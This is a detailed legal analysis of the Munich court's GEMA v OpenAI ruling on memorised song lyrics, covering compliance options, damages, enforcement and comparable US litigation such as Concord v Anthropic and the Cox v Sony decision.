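In 2026 tests, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained large parts of books from commercial systems, which shows that operators' general safeguards are unreliable. But those safeguards would have to protect a huge number of books, so the tests do not show that a filter built for nine short texts would fail.

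A filter does not change the model's parameters, however, so it cannot satisfy the model ban. In the judges' view, a model contains a copy even if people can perceive the work only with special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters (paragraph 189). OpenAI's engineers have that access even when a filter keeps the lyrics from the public, so by that reasoning a filtered model still contains a copy.

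GEMA also made this argument against the operator of the song generator Suno, saying that Suno's safeguards prevented infringing outputs but did nothing about memorisation. In that case too, LG München I issued separate bans for the model and the outputs.

But a good filter would make a breach of the model ban hard to prove. GEMA got ChatGPT to display the lyrics, which showed that the models contained them. If ChatGPT no longer displays them, GEMA will have to rely on other evidence, such as measurements of the probability a model assigns to the next word, and these depend on what access OpenAI allows. In practice, GEMA may therefore be able to police only the output ban, while compliance with the model ban would depend more on OpenAI's honesty and caution.

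### Can OpenAI remove the lyrics from its models?

The most thorough method is to train a new model without the lyrics, which OpenAI told the court would take six months. The company would first have to find the nine songs in its training data, where they may appear on many websites and in slightly different versions, with typing errors or guitar chords between the lines. It may miss some copies, but repetition seems to be a main cause of memorisation, so removing most of them should still help a great deal. GEMA similarly suggested that OpenAI could train on data from which it had effectively removed duplicates (paragraph 70).

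This is manageable for nine songs. Covering GEMA's whole repertoire would be a far larger task, and OpenAI would need reliable copies of all the lyrics to know what to look for.

OpenAI could instead try to remove the songs from an existing model, which researchers call unlearning. It told the court that current research offers no way to unlearn a particular text, but also that it keeps adjusting its models' parameters so that they do not produce unwanted content. Both statements can be true if the adjustments stop a model from outputting a text without erasing it. Such a model would still breach the ban, because the judges asked whether the lyrics are reproducible, regardless of whether ChatGPT displays them.

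Published tests of unlearning partly support OpenAI. *MUSE*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper by Shi and colleagues, tested eight methods of removing *Harry Potter* books and news articles from models with seven billion parameters. Most reduced word-for-word repetition to some degree, but they often made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly on large amounts of text or repeated removal requests. The lyrics of nine songs are a small amount of text, so OpenAI might do better than these results suggest. It would still have to be sure that the lyrics were gone and not merely harder to extract.

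OpenAI could also move the affected models out of Germany and argue that it no longer copies the lyrics there, a possibility the judges did not discuss. GEMA sought protection for Germany only, and OpenAI keeps its models on servers in several European countries, including one site in Germany. In the Suno case, the order against copies in the model expressly refers to storage on German territory. Moving the servers would not help with the output ban, because people in Germany could still call up the lyrics. GEMA could also sue in the country where the models ended up, since every EU state has to protect the same reproduction right.

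Finally, OpenAI could obtain a licence. Both bans apply only to use without GEMA's consent, so a suitable licence would let OpenAI comply immediately without changing the technology. GEMA says OpenAI should have acquired the rights before training and operating ChatGPT. According to JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, OpenAI would probably have to accept a GEMA licence if the ruling stands.

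OpenAI and GEMA would have to negotiate a licence for these lyrics, because no ready-made one existed. GEMA had published a licensing model for generative AI, but it told the court that this covered songs as music, not the lyrics in dispute, and that it had not offered OpenAI any particular model (paragraph 224). German law generally obliges collecting societies such as GEMA to license on reasonable terms. If the parties disagree only about the price, a user can normally pay the undisputed part, deposit the rest and start using the works.

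The options compare as follows:

| Measure | Output ban | Model ban | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Yes, if it also catches short and altered passages | No | Ordinary phrases also occur in the lyrics |
| Unlearning | Yes, if it works | Only if the lyrics are no longer reproducible | Methods are unreliable and can damage the model |
| New model without the lyrics | Yes, except perhaps for lyrics found by web search | Yes | About six months, by OpenAI's account |
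| Servers outside Germany | No | Arguably | GEMA could sue in the other country |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | GEMA and OpenAI have to agree on terms |

OpenAI could sensibly filter the answers immediately and leave the lyrics out of its next model. In the meantime, running an affected model in Germany would still breach the model ban once the ban became enforceable. OpenAI could avoid this only by withdrawing the model or getting a licence.

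### What does the EU's code of practice add?

OpenAI has also made promises about copyright outside this lawsuit. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 as a voluntary way of showing that they meet such duties, and OpenAI signed it. In the chapter on copyright, signatories commit themselves to:

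- adopt a copyright policy, keep it up to date and apply it;
- collect only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web;
- respect reservations of rights that crawlers can read;
- take appropriate and proportionate technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms;
- name a contact for rights holders and accept their complaints.

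The fourth commitment largely overlaps with the output ban but is less strict. A signatory has to take proportionate precautions, whereas the Munich court ordered OpenAI not to give out the lyrics. The commitments contain nothing comparable to the model ban, so a company could filter its outputs well, keep every commitment in this chapter, and still have all nine lyrics in its models.

The code therefore gives OpenAI no defence against GEMA and leaves the courts to decide what infringes copyright. It may be more useful to songwriters who are not part of this case, because they can use the complaints procedure to report that a chatbot gives out their lyrics. The procedure resembles the notice system that some scholars want for AI outputs, but a complaint does not carry the threat of a €250,000 fine.

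### Was the ban disproportionate?

OpenAI told the court that if the scope of a ban was unclear, it might have to withdraw its service from Germany. It considered this grossly disproportionate, because song lyrics are a very small part of what people use ChatGPT for, and argued that a shutdown would harm education, science and the economy as well as OpenAI. It added that anyone can already read the nine lyrics online for free. If the court did impose a ban, OpenAI wanted at least six months to comply.

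The judges left open whether a German court can ever refuse a copyright injunction as disproportionate (paragraph 227). Patent law has expressly allowed this in exceptional cases since 2021. The Copyright Act contains a similar rule for orders to destroy or recall infringing copies, but not for orders to stop infringing. The judges decided that OpenAI would fail even under the general principle of good faith, because it had not shown any special hardship beyond the inconvenience that every injunction causes.

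The judges gave little weight to the effect on the public, because courts can consider other people's interests only indirectly. Other companies offer this technology, so users could switch to models that do not infringe or are licensed, and OpenAI could take a licence itself. The judges also knew of no principle that lets a company use a work without permission because somebody else has already put it online for free without permission.

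The point about other providers is weaker than it looks because it depends on there being comparable models without the copyright problem, and the court named none in its judgment. Large models generally memorise some of their training data, and well-known songs are among the texts they are most likely to memorise. In the Suno case, the same judges said that not all models memorise their training data. That may be true, but it may not help someone in Germany who needs a chatbot as good as ChatGPT.

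The licence is a better answer to the threat of a shutdown. OpenAI would have to leave Germany only if it could neither change its models nor agree on a price for nine song lyrics, and it did not show that either was impossible. After the ruling, an OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the decision did not affect the millions of people and businesses in Germany that use its technology. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning to the court, unless the company expected to win on appeal or to comply easily.

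OpenAI could reply that this turns the ban into a bargaining tool, because a company that risks having to replace an entire model may pay far more for nine songs than they are worth. The judges rejected a similar argument when they decided that GEMA's suit was not an abuse. In *GEMA v Suno*, where they had to apply US law to part of the claim, they added that a licence covers not only the fee but also how long, where and how the licensee may use the works (paragraph 541).

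The judges also refused the six-month grace period, for a fairly strong reason. GEMA's warning letter had reached OpenAI in November 2024, a year before the judgment, and by its own account OpenAI could have trained a new model in six months (paragraph 229). It presented model 5 nine months after the letter, though it is not clear from the judgment whether OpenAI had left the nine lyrics out.

German courts generally expect a company that carries on after a warning to bear the risk of being wrong. OpenAI arguably had good reason to wait for a ruling, because no German court had yet decided whether a model can be a copy, and the judges acknowledged that the law was unsettled. But it could have used the year to prepare for losing.

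### Can GEMA enforce the judgment during the appeal?

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME, so the judgment is not final. GEMA may still enforce most of it if it first provides security, such as a bank guarantee. The court set the security at €200,000 for each ban, €40,000 for the disclosure and €20,000 for the newspaper notice. The last amount has no obvious use, because GEMA may publish the notice only after the judgment becomes final.

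The court cannot fine OpenAI for breaching a ban until GEMA provides the security for that ban. The security protects OpenAI if its appeal succeeds, because German law would then make GEMA pay for any loss caused by early enforcement, even if GEMA did nothing wrong. GEMA's risk could be much greater than the €400,000 in security it would need for both bans. If OpenAI switched off or retrained a model under the threat of fines and later won, it could try to recover the cost from GEMA.

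OpenAI had asked for security based on its German revenue. It argued that the model ban would force it to stop operating in Germany until the appeal was decided, with the hearing alone about 18 months away. The judges pointed out that this conflicted with its claim that a new model takes six months to train (paragraph 315). Because OpenAI would have to limit its own losses, the judges could consider six months at most. Even for that period, OpenAI had given only a percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions, without offering evidence or explaining whether it had deducted the costs it would save.

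OpenAI could raise this again on appeal, as a recent patent case shows. In OLG München's *Evidente Ermessensfehlerhaftigkeit der Bemessung einer Vollstreckungssicherheit* (2026), roughly "obvious error of discretion in setting security for enforcement", the Munich Higher Regional Court suspended an injunction because a different chamber of the regional court had given untenable reasons for the amount of security. One of its reasons was that high security would let large companies infringe small companies' patents. The appeal judges did not decide whether that was true and could not see how it was relevant to the case. OpenAI's appeal is before the sixth senate, which also decided the patent case.

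The ruling helps OpenAI only a little. The judges in *GEMA v OpenAI* rejected OpenAI's figures because OpenAI had not supported them, and did not rely on policy arguments of that kind. But €200,000 is a small sum for a service with millions of German users, and better evidence of the likely loss might persuade the higher court to raise the amount.

To have enforcement suspended for other reasons, OpenAI would have to meet a strict test. OLG München explained that the claimant's interests normally come first, because the security already protects the defendant. A court makes an exception if a brief examination shows that the judgment will not stand, at least for the reasons given. It can also do so if the outcome is open and the defendant faces exceptional, irreparable harm. OpenAI may find the first condition hard to meet, since scholars disagree about whether a model can be a copy and the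 judges gave detailed reasons for their view. The second requires harm well beyond the usual effects of enforcement, and although OpenAI could not take back information it had disclosed to GEMA, the same is true of every disclosure order.

There appears to be no public report that GEMA has provided security or that a court has suspended enforcement. *KI-Urteil* mentioned only the pending appeal when it covered the Suno ruling at the end of July 2026. GEMA has a reason to wait, because enforcing the judgment early over nine songs would expose it to a large claim for damages. If it has waited, OpenAI has not yet risked a fine under either ban, regardless of what its current models contain.

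## How much does OpenAI have to pay?

The amount of damages has not yet been decided. LG München I declared that the two OpenAI companies must compensate GEMA for all the harm that their use of the nine lyrics has caused or will cause (paragraph 294). The only payment it fixed was €4,620.70 in legal fees, plus interest.

Some press coverage was imprecise about what OpenAI owes. Klos wrote that the judges had ordered OpenAI to "pay damages", under a headline that it must pay GEMA a licence fee. RTTNews' *German Court Rules Against OpenAI For Using Song Lyrics Without License* (2025) more precisely noted that the amount was still open. The judges did not order OpenAI to take a licence. OpenAI can comply by no longer using the lyrics, but would still owe damages for past use.

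### How does a declaration of liability work?

GEMA could not name a sum because only OpenAI knows how often ChatGPT gave out the lyrics and how much money it made. In that situation, German law lets a claimant ask first for a ruling that the defendant is liable in principle. The rest normally goes like this:

1. OpenAI discloses the extent of the use and its revenue.
2. GEMA picks a method of calculation and names a sum.
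3. The two sides settle, or GEMA sues for payment.
4. If GEMA sues, the court decides only how much OpenAI owes. Once the declaration is final, OpenAI cannot argue again that it did nothing wrong.

A final declaration also gives GEMA plenty of time, because the claim then expires after 30 years instead of the usual three.

OpenAI objected that the lyricists had assigned to GEMA only claims that existed in late 2024, while GEMA also wanted compensation for future harm. The judges relied on the assignment without discussing this objection (paragraph 153). The objection probably matters little, because GEMA has held the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI systems since late 2024 and can claim for later infringements itself.

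Damages for the earliest months are more open to dispute. OpenAI has to account for its use of the lyrics from 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI added GPT-4 only in March 2023, and the court made no finding that GPT-3.5 had memorised the nine lyrics. GEMA may have to prove that it had if it wants damages for that period.

### Where does the €4,620.70 come from?

A rights holder who sends a justified warning letter in Germany can recover the lawyer's fee for it. The recoverable fee depends on the value of the claims, not on the hours worked. GEMA valued its claims at €600,000 and asked for €5,049.70. The judges accepted a value of only €480,000 because the letter also included the claims over false attribution, which failed (paragraph 298).

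The court then allowed 1.3 times the basic statutory fee, plus a flat €20 for expenses. The basic fee for a claim of €480,000 was €3,539, so the total was 1.3 × €3,539 + €20 = €4,620.70. The fee scale rises slowly at this level, so GEMA lost only €429 when the court cut €120,000 from the value of the claim. Interest has been accruing since 26 February 2025 at five percentage points above the official base rate, or roughly €300 a year.

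OpenAI bears 80% of the costs of the lawsuit because €480,000 is 80% of €600,000. These costs cover court fees and both sides' lawyers, but only at statutory rates. Klos lists eight lawyers on OpenAI's team, and OpenAI must pay anything they charge above those rates, even if it wins on appeal.

Most of the €480,000 probably relates to the bans rather than to damages. The security for enforcement, which follows GEMA's figures for the relative value of its claims, is €400,000 for the two bans and €40,000 for the disclosure. If the €480,000 is divided in the same way, about €40,000 is left for the damages claim. That would be only a provisional figure for calculating fees, and GEMA could later claim more or less.

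### Why was OpenAI negligent?

Unlike an injunction, damages for copyright infringement require fault, which means intention or negligence. OpenAI denied fault, but the judges found it at least negligent (paragraph 232). They did not have to decide whether it had acted intentionally, because German damages are meant to compensate and are not higher for deliberate infringement.

Under copyright law's strict standard, anyone who uses a protected work must check carefully that they are allowed to, and be sure of it. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics without GEMA's permission, so it needed a good reason to believe that permission wasn't required.

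The judges pointed to two studies as proof that OpenAI knew of the risk. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found more than 600 word-for-word passages from the training data in text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI helped them confirm the matches, and one of the researchers worked for OpenAI's parent company at the time. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted a considerable amount of training data from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They told the parent company before publishing.

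The first study appeared before ChatGPT launched, so on the court's reasoning OpenAI was negligent from the first day. If its negligence had begun only with GEMA's warning letter in November 2024, OpenAI would owe damages for about one year up to the judgment rather than nearly three.

OpenAI could object that neither study tested models 4 and 4o or the nine lyrics. It could also object that Nasr and colleagues asked the chatbot to repeat a single word forever until it broke off and produced training text, rather than simply asking for the words of a song such as "Männer". But negligence does not require OpenAI to have foreseen these particular answers. It was enough that its models were known to retain training texts, and that those texts included protected works. The measures OpenAI says it takes against such outputs show some care, but they also confirm that it took the risk seriously.

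Another weakness is that the judges attributed the parent company's knowledge to the defendants without explaining why. The researchers had dealt with the parent company, but GEMA sued two other companies in the group. An appeal court might want a reason but could easily find one, because both studies were public and a company that offers a language model to millions of people can be expected to follow research on it.

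### Why was unsettled law no excuse?

OpenAI also argued that it had made an excusable mistake about the law. The judges accepted part of this argument, agreeing that the highest courts had not clarified how far the reproduction right and the text and data mining exception extend, and that no scholarly view clearly prevailed (paragraph 233).

That did not help OpenAI. Citing a 2025 decision of the Federal Labour Court, the judges said that a mistake about the law is excusable only if a careful person had no reason to expect the courts to disagree. The ordinary risk of losing a lawsuit is not an excuse. A company must also examine the law closely and take advice where necessary, and OpenAI had not even claimed to have done so.

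The excuse is therefore weaker when legal opinion is more divided. OpenAI told Klos after the ruling that the case "raises new legal questions". That is true, but under this test it is a reason to expect that a court might decide against the company.

The strict rule is hard on companies that work with new technology, because there is rarely settled case law when they start. But a more lenient rule would leave songwriters without damages for as long as the law remained unclear, even though they had no say in whether to take the risk. OpenAI could have asked for a licence, left the lyrics out or set money aside, so the strict rule seems fairer, at least where the company earns money from the use while the law is unclear.

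### Could OpenAI pay instead of stopping?

Section 100 of the German Copyright Act sometimes lets an infringer pay compensation instead of stopping. The infringer must have acted neither intentionally nor negligently, stopping must threaten it with disproportionately great harm, and it must be reasonable to expect the rights holder to accept money. The compensation is the fee that would have been appropriate under a contract. Once the infringer has paid it, the law treats the rights holder as having consented to the usual use of the work.

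For OpenAI this would have been close to a compulsory licence. It could have kept its models running in Germany by paying for nine songs, without GEMA's agreement. But OpenAI's negligence ruled this out, so the judges did not have to examine the other conditions.

The finding of negligence therefore affects OpenAI's freedom of choice more than the amount it owes. As a fallback, GEMA had asked for the return of whatever OpenAI had gained unjustly by using the lyrics. That claim does not require fault, so OpenAI would probably have owed GEMA something even if it had not been negligent. German courts usually measure such claims by the appropriate licence fee.

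### Three ways to calculate the damages

Section 97(2) of the Copyright Act lets GEMA choose among three methods of calculating damages. It can choose the one that produces the highest sum, and can still switch methods during a lawsuit over the amount, but it cannot add the results together.

The first is GEMA's **actual loss**, including lost profit. GEMA would have to show what it would have earned without the infringement, for example from lyrics websites that lost visitors to ChatGPT. This looks unpromising because GEMA told the court that it had granted no licences for online use of these lyrics, so it is unclear what income it could have lost.

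GEMA could instead claim the **infringer's profit**. Courts let the infringer deduct only costs that relate directly to the infringing product, not general overheads, so OpenAI may have made a profit in this sense even if the company lost money. But GEMA can claim only the part of the profit that results from using the lyrics, which is probably small because hardly anyone subscribes to ChatGPT to read them. The disclosure order covers OpenAI's revenue but not its costs, so GEMA cannot calculate the profit from that information alone.

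The remaining method is the **licence analogy**, which German rights holders use most. A court asks what fee reasonable parties would have agreed beforehand if they had known how extensive the use would be. It doesn't matter whether GEMA would have granted a licence or OpenAI would have wanted one. If there is no established price, the court may estimate one.

OpenAI cannot defeat this method by saying that it would have left the nine songs out of its training data. It can still argue that a reasonable buyer would pay little for texts that a general chatbot hardly needs. GEMA could reply that a reasonable seller would want a high price because the use is hard to reverse: OpenAI itself says a model cannot unlearn a text.

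### An example with invented figures

Suppose the parties would have agreed on a share of the revenue that the lyrics bring in. The fee is then:

revenue from ChatGPT in Germany × share of that revenue due to the nine lyrics × licence rate

All the figures that follow are invented. Assume revenue of €1 billion over the whole period, of which one part in 100,000 is due to the lyrics, and a licence rate of 20%. The lyrics account for €10,000 of the revenue, and the fee is €2,000. The table shows what happens if one figure changes and the other two stay the same:

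| Input | Low figure | High figure | Resulting fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €500 million | €2 billion | €1,000 to €4,000 |
| Share due to the lyrics | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | €200 to €20,000 |
| Licence rate | 10% | 30% | €1,000 to €3,000 |

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the fee. The share due to the lyrics matters most because it is by far the hardest to estimate. OpenAI knows its revenue, and licence rates tend to stay within a certain range, but an estimate of the share could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

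The disclosure will help only partly. OpenAI has to state how many answers contained the lyrics, but the order does not mention the total number of answers ChatGPT gave, which GEMA would need for comparison. Counting answers also treats each one as worth the same, whether it contains a children's song or working software.

GEMA could avoid the problem by arguing for a fixed fee. At an invented price of €2,000 per song per year, nine songs over three years would cost €54,000, or 27 times the fee in the first calculation. The form of the licence may therefore affect the amount even more than the share does.

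The judgment gives some support for a fixed fee. The judges held that OpenAI copied the lyrics in its models and made them accessible, however many people asked for them. A reasonable licence might therefore charge for the copying and the access as well as for each answer. OpenAI would reply that lyrics few people request are worth little wherever they are stored. If the appeal court decides that the models contain no copies, GEMA will lose one argument for a fixed fee, but could still argue that OpenAI made the lyrics accessible.

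GEMA probably cannot charge separately for the copy in the model, the copy in the answer and making the lyrics available, because a reasonable licensee would want a single licence covering everything it needs to run the chatbot. German courts let GEMA charge twice its normal tariff for some unlicensed public performances, to help pay for monitoring, but they have kept this exception narrow.

A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay any of these hypothetical sums. Klos also expects the commercial impact of the ruling to be manageable. OpenAI would have to pay more for a licence covering all the lyrics GEMA represents, or in damages for them if GEMA brought further lawsuits.

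### Does GEMA's licence model set the price?

GEMA has published a price for generative AI, but only for music. GEMA's *Two components* describes the pricing model, which dates from September 2024. Under the first component, an AI provider pays 30% of its net income from the system, including subscription fees. If the system earns little or nothing, the provider pays a minimum royalty based on how much output the system generates. This component applies to every provider of generative AI services on the German market, wherever the training took place.

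The second component covers later uses of AI-generated music, such as streaming or background music in a shop. Songwriters are to receive at least as large a share of the income from these uses as they would for music made by people. GEMA seems to want the same structure in its case against Suno. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs and for users' later use of those outputs.

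The judges rejected OpenAI's claim that the lawsuit was an abuse. They considered GEMA's licensing model irrelevant to that claim because it does not cover the lyrics in dispute (paragraph 224), so they did not decide whether 30% is reasonable.

GEMA told the court that it had not offered OpenAI any particular licensing model, but some reports contradict this. Music Business Worldwide's *GEMA wins landmark ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT’s use of song lyrics* states that GEMA offered OpenAI the model in September 2024. The misunderstanding may come from GEMA's own announcement of the ruling, in which GEMA wrote that it already offers a model for AI providers and that OpenAI had been generally unwilling to follow "this or any other licensing model". That model is a published offer to the whole industry, which is different from an offer to OpenAI for these nine texts.

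GEMA might still cite the 30% when it calculates its damages, but a court would have good reason to be cautious. GEMA set the rate itself, nearly two years after ChatGPT launched. The rate also suits a service such as Suno, where music is the entire product. It would give €300 million on the invented €1 billion above, which is far too much for nine lyrics in a chatbot that people mostly use for other things. Before applying the rate, a court would have to estimate how much of the revenue relates to the lyrics, which is the most uncertain figure in the example.

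Prices that companies have agreed to pay would be better evidence. In July 2026, GEMA launched PLAI, a licensed set of music data for training AI, and announced the German company Klangio as its first customer. Klangio makes software that turns recordings into sheet music, and uses about 178,000 sound files from the collection. The deal shows that a market for licensed training data is developing, but it is of little help in valuing the lyrics. GEMA has not announced what Klangio pays, and PLAI is meant for tools whose output does not compete with the original works. GEMA also stressed that PLAI does not affect the licences it expects from generative AI providers.

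### Has OpenAI paid anything yet?

There appears to be no public report that OpenAI has paid GEMA, disclosed its figures or started talks about a licence, though confidential talks are possible. After the Munich ruling, OpenAI told Klos that it was having "productive conversations with many organisations around the world", but did not name GEMA. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, a statement on the Suno ruling of 31 July 2026, mentions OpenAI's appeal but no payment or agreement.

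The Suno case is at a similar stage. According to *KI-Urteil*, the court ordered Suno's operator to disclose information about its profits but has not finally decided on damages. Neither case has yet established how much an AI company must pay for a song in its model.

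## How have courts in other countries divided responsibility?

AI companies in other countries have also argued that users are responsible for what the companies' systems produce. An English judge rejected this argument a week before the Munich judgment, though under trade mark law. In the United States, a ruling is pending in a case about song lyrics that closely resembles GEMA's. In disputes over pictures of the same superhero, Chinese courts have treated one company as a direct infringer and another as only a contributor.

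### When does an American company make a copy?

Under American copyright law, a direct infringer is liable even if it did not know it was infringing. That rule alone would make a copy shop liable whenever a customer photocopied a novel, so courts generally also require "volitional conduct". This means the defendant must have directly caused the copy, though it need not have intended to infringe. Providing a system that somebody else uses to copy is not enough. German courts ask a similar question when they look for control over the act.

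Federal appeals courts apply this requirement in slightly different ways. In 2008 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered a service from the cable company Cablevision that recorded television programmes on the company's servers at customers' request. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because the system carried out their commands automatically. The judges saw a significant difference between giving a command to a machine and asking an employee to operate it.

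That distinction favours OpenAI, since no employee reads a prompt before ChatGPT answers. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, made a similar argument when the publishers of two reference works sued it over its outputs. It said that the end user engages in the volitional conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). It repeated the argument against two newspapers a few months later. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) quotes it complaining of "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, much as OpenAI complained about GEMA's lawyers.

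But Cablevision's customers recorded programmes from television channels, whereas the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers came from a model that OpenAI had trained. Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished copy shops from video-on-demand services in a 2014 Supreme Court case about Aereo, which streamed broadcast television. He wrote that both respond automatically to customers, but that the video service chooses the content and can therefore infringe directly. Scalia was dissenting, so courts need not follow him. OpenAI could also reply that it gathered training data in bulk and never assembled a catalogue of songs.

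The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks among other things whether a company exercised control or selected the material. Applying this test in 2019, it held the property website Zillow directly liable for several thousand photographs that Zillow had selected and tagged for a searchable section about home design, but not for photographs that others had supplied for property listings.

### Song lyrics from Claude

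In *Concord v Anthropic*, eight music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over lyrics in answers from its chatbot, Claude. Their evidence resembles GEMA's but covers far more songs. In *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers state that Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs in the case when asked for them directly.

The publishers argue that Anthropic's conduct was volitional because it selected the lyrics as training data and started the copying. They also cite a ruling that automated steps are still volitional if a company designed its software to perform them for its own profit. Anthropic says the lyrics were in web text that it collected along with billions of other works. A judge might see bulk collection as a weaker form of selection than Zillow's tagging of particular pictures. But the publishers claim that Anthropic's internal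 records show it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. If that is true, it is stronger evidence of control than the Munich judges had against OpenAI.

The publishers also point out that Claude sometimes produced their lyrics when nobody had asked for them. If the user were the infringer, someone who asked for a new song and received lines from an existing one would be liable for an infringement they didn't want and couldn't prevent. This is a good reason not to blame that user, but it is weaker for a prompt such as "What are the lyrics of 'Männer'?", because the person typing it wants exactly those lyrics.

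Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks AI copyright cases. The second argument is much stronger if the first is correct. A publisher cannot infringe its own copyright, so if the user makes the copy, an output requested by the publisher's agent does not infringe. But if Anthropic makes the copy, the agent has only gathered evidence of the copying. The publishers cite earlier cases in which courts accepted this kind of evidence from investigators.

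Even if Anthropic made the copies, it could still win under fair use. This American defence allows some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to the defence for training and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute. No ruling appears to have been publicly reported since then.

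Two related suits are at an earlier stage. In one, music publishers accuse Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. A California judge dismissed their claims on 4 November 2026 but let them file an amended complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. In the other, the music company BMG also claims that Claude gives out its lyrics. Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss that claim for its newer models, and the hearing is set for 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

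### What did Cox v Sony change?

Rights holders in the United States used to have a second legal option, contributory liability, which can make a company liable for helping its users infringe, even if it copies nothing itself. Before 2026, they typically argued that the company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

The publishers in *Concord* also tried this route. Judge Lee rejected their first attempt in March 2025 because they had not adequately alleged infringement by third parties, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). After they amended their complaint, she let the claims go ahead in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She thought it plausible that Anthropic knew users were obtaining lyrics, partly because it had built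 guardrails to prevent this.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who shared pirated music. Seven of the nine justices held that knowledge is not enough, and the other two agreed only with the result, according to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026). A provider is now liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service for infringement. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* that a rights holder can show this intention in two ways:

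- The provider actively encouraged the infringement.
- The provider sold a service tailored to infringement.

Cox had neither induced infringement nor offered a service tailored to it. It had warned customers, suspended their service and sometimes cut them off, which the justices saw as discouraging infringement. A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* explains. The Supreme Court used the same idea decades earlier to protect the sale of video recorders.

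A general chatbot would easily meet this standard, because people use it to write emails, fix computer code and plan holidays. After *Cox*, guardrails also help the operator, because they suggest that it did not intend any infringement. In 2025, they had instead suggested that Anthropic knew about the infringement.

The ruling quickly affected the AI cases. On 19 April 2026, less than four weeks later, the publishers told Anthropic they would not pursue their claims for contributory and vicarious liability, as Concord Music Group (2026) and the other publishers confirmed in a court filing. Vicarious liability applies to somebody who profits from another person's infringement and has the power to stop it. The *New York Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) on the legal blog Chat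 GPT Is Eating the World.

In August, Judge Sidney Stein formally dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The dismissal is with prejudice, so they cannot bring the claims again. Stein also refused to let two newspapers add a contributory claim against Microsoft. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his orders.

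*Cox* leaves American rights holders in a riskier position than GEMA. If a court decides that the user makes the copy, rights holders will probably have no claim against the operator unless they can prove vicarious liability. A German court can still order a company to stop if it only contributes to an infringement. Some American judges may hesitate to name the user as the copier when that would leave the songwriter without a defendant worth suing.

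### What remains of the claims against OpenAI?

The newspapers and authors still claim that OpenAI infringes directly. Judge Stein is handling their cases together in New York, after a dozen similar suits were combined in April 2025.

He has allowed several claims over ChatGPT's answers to go ahead. In October 2025 he ruled that authors could pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of novels such as *A Game of Thrones*. In December he reached a similar conclusion in a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). At this early stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so these rulings do not settle whether OpenAI or the user makes the copy.

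The newspapers' case, unlike GEMA's, has produced a figure for how often ChatGPT reproduces text. In a brief of 23 October 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's side and concerns news articles, which people probably ask a chatbot to recite less often than songs. If it is right, 100 million chats would still contain about 120 such outputs.

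The rarity of an output is more relevant to damages and fair use, since a chatbot that rarely repeats an article is unlikely to replace the newspaper that published it. It does not determine who made the output.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The most important question is whether training on protected works is fair use. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The cases were still pending that month.

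### How would GEMA fare in the United States?

GEMA's claim would probably survive an early attempt to dismiss it, and would then depend on whether OpenAI's conduct was volitional. In California, GEMA could argue that OpenAI selected the lyrics for training and controlled the model that reproduced them. In New York, OpenAI could compare itself to Cablevision. GEMA could reply, as it did in Munich, that a recording service, unlike ChatGPT, is neutral about content. GEMA's argument seems stronger, but no American appeals court appears to have accepted it for a chatbot.

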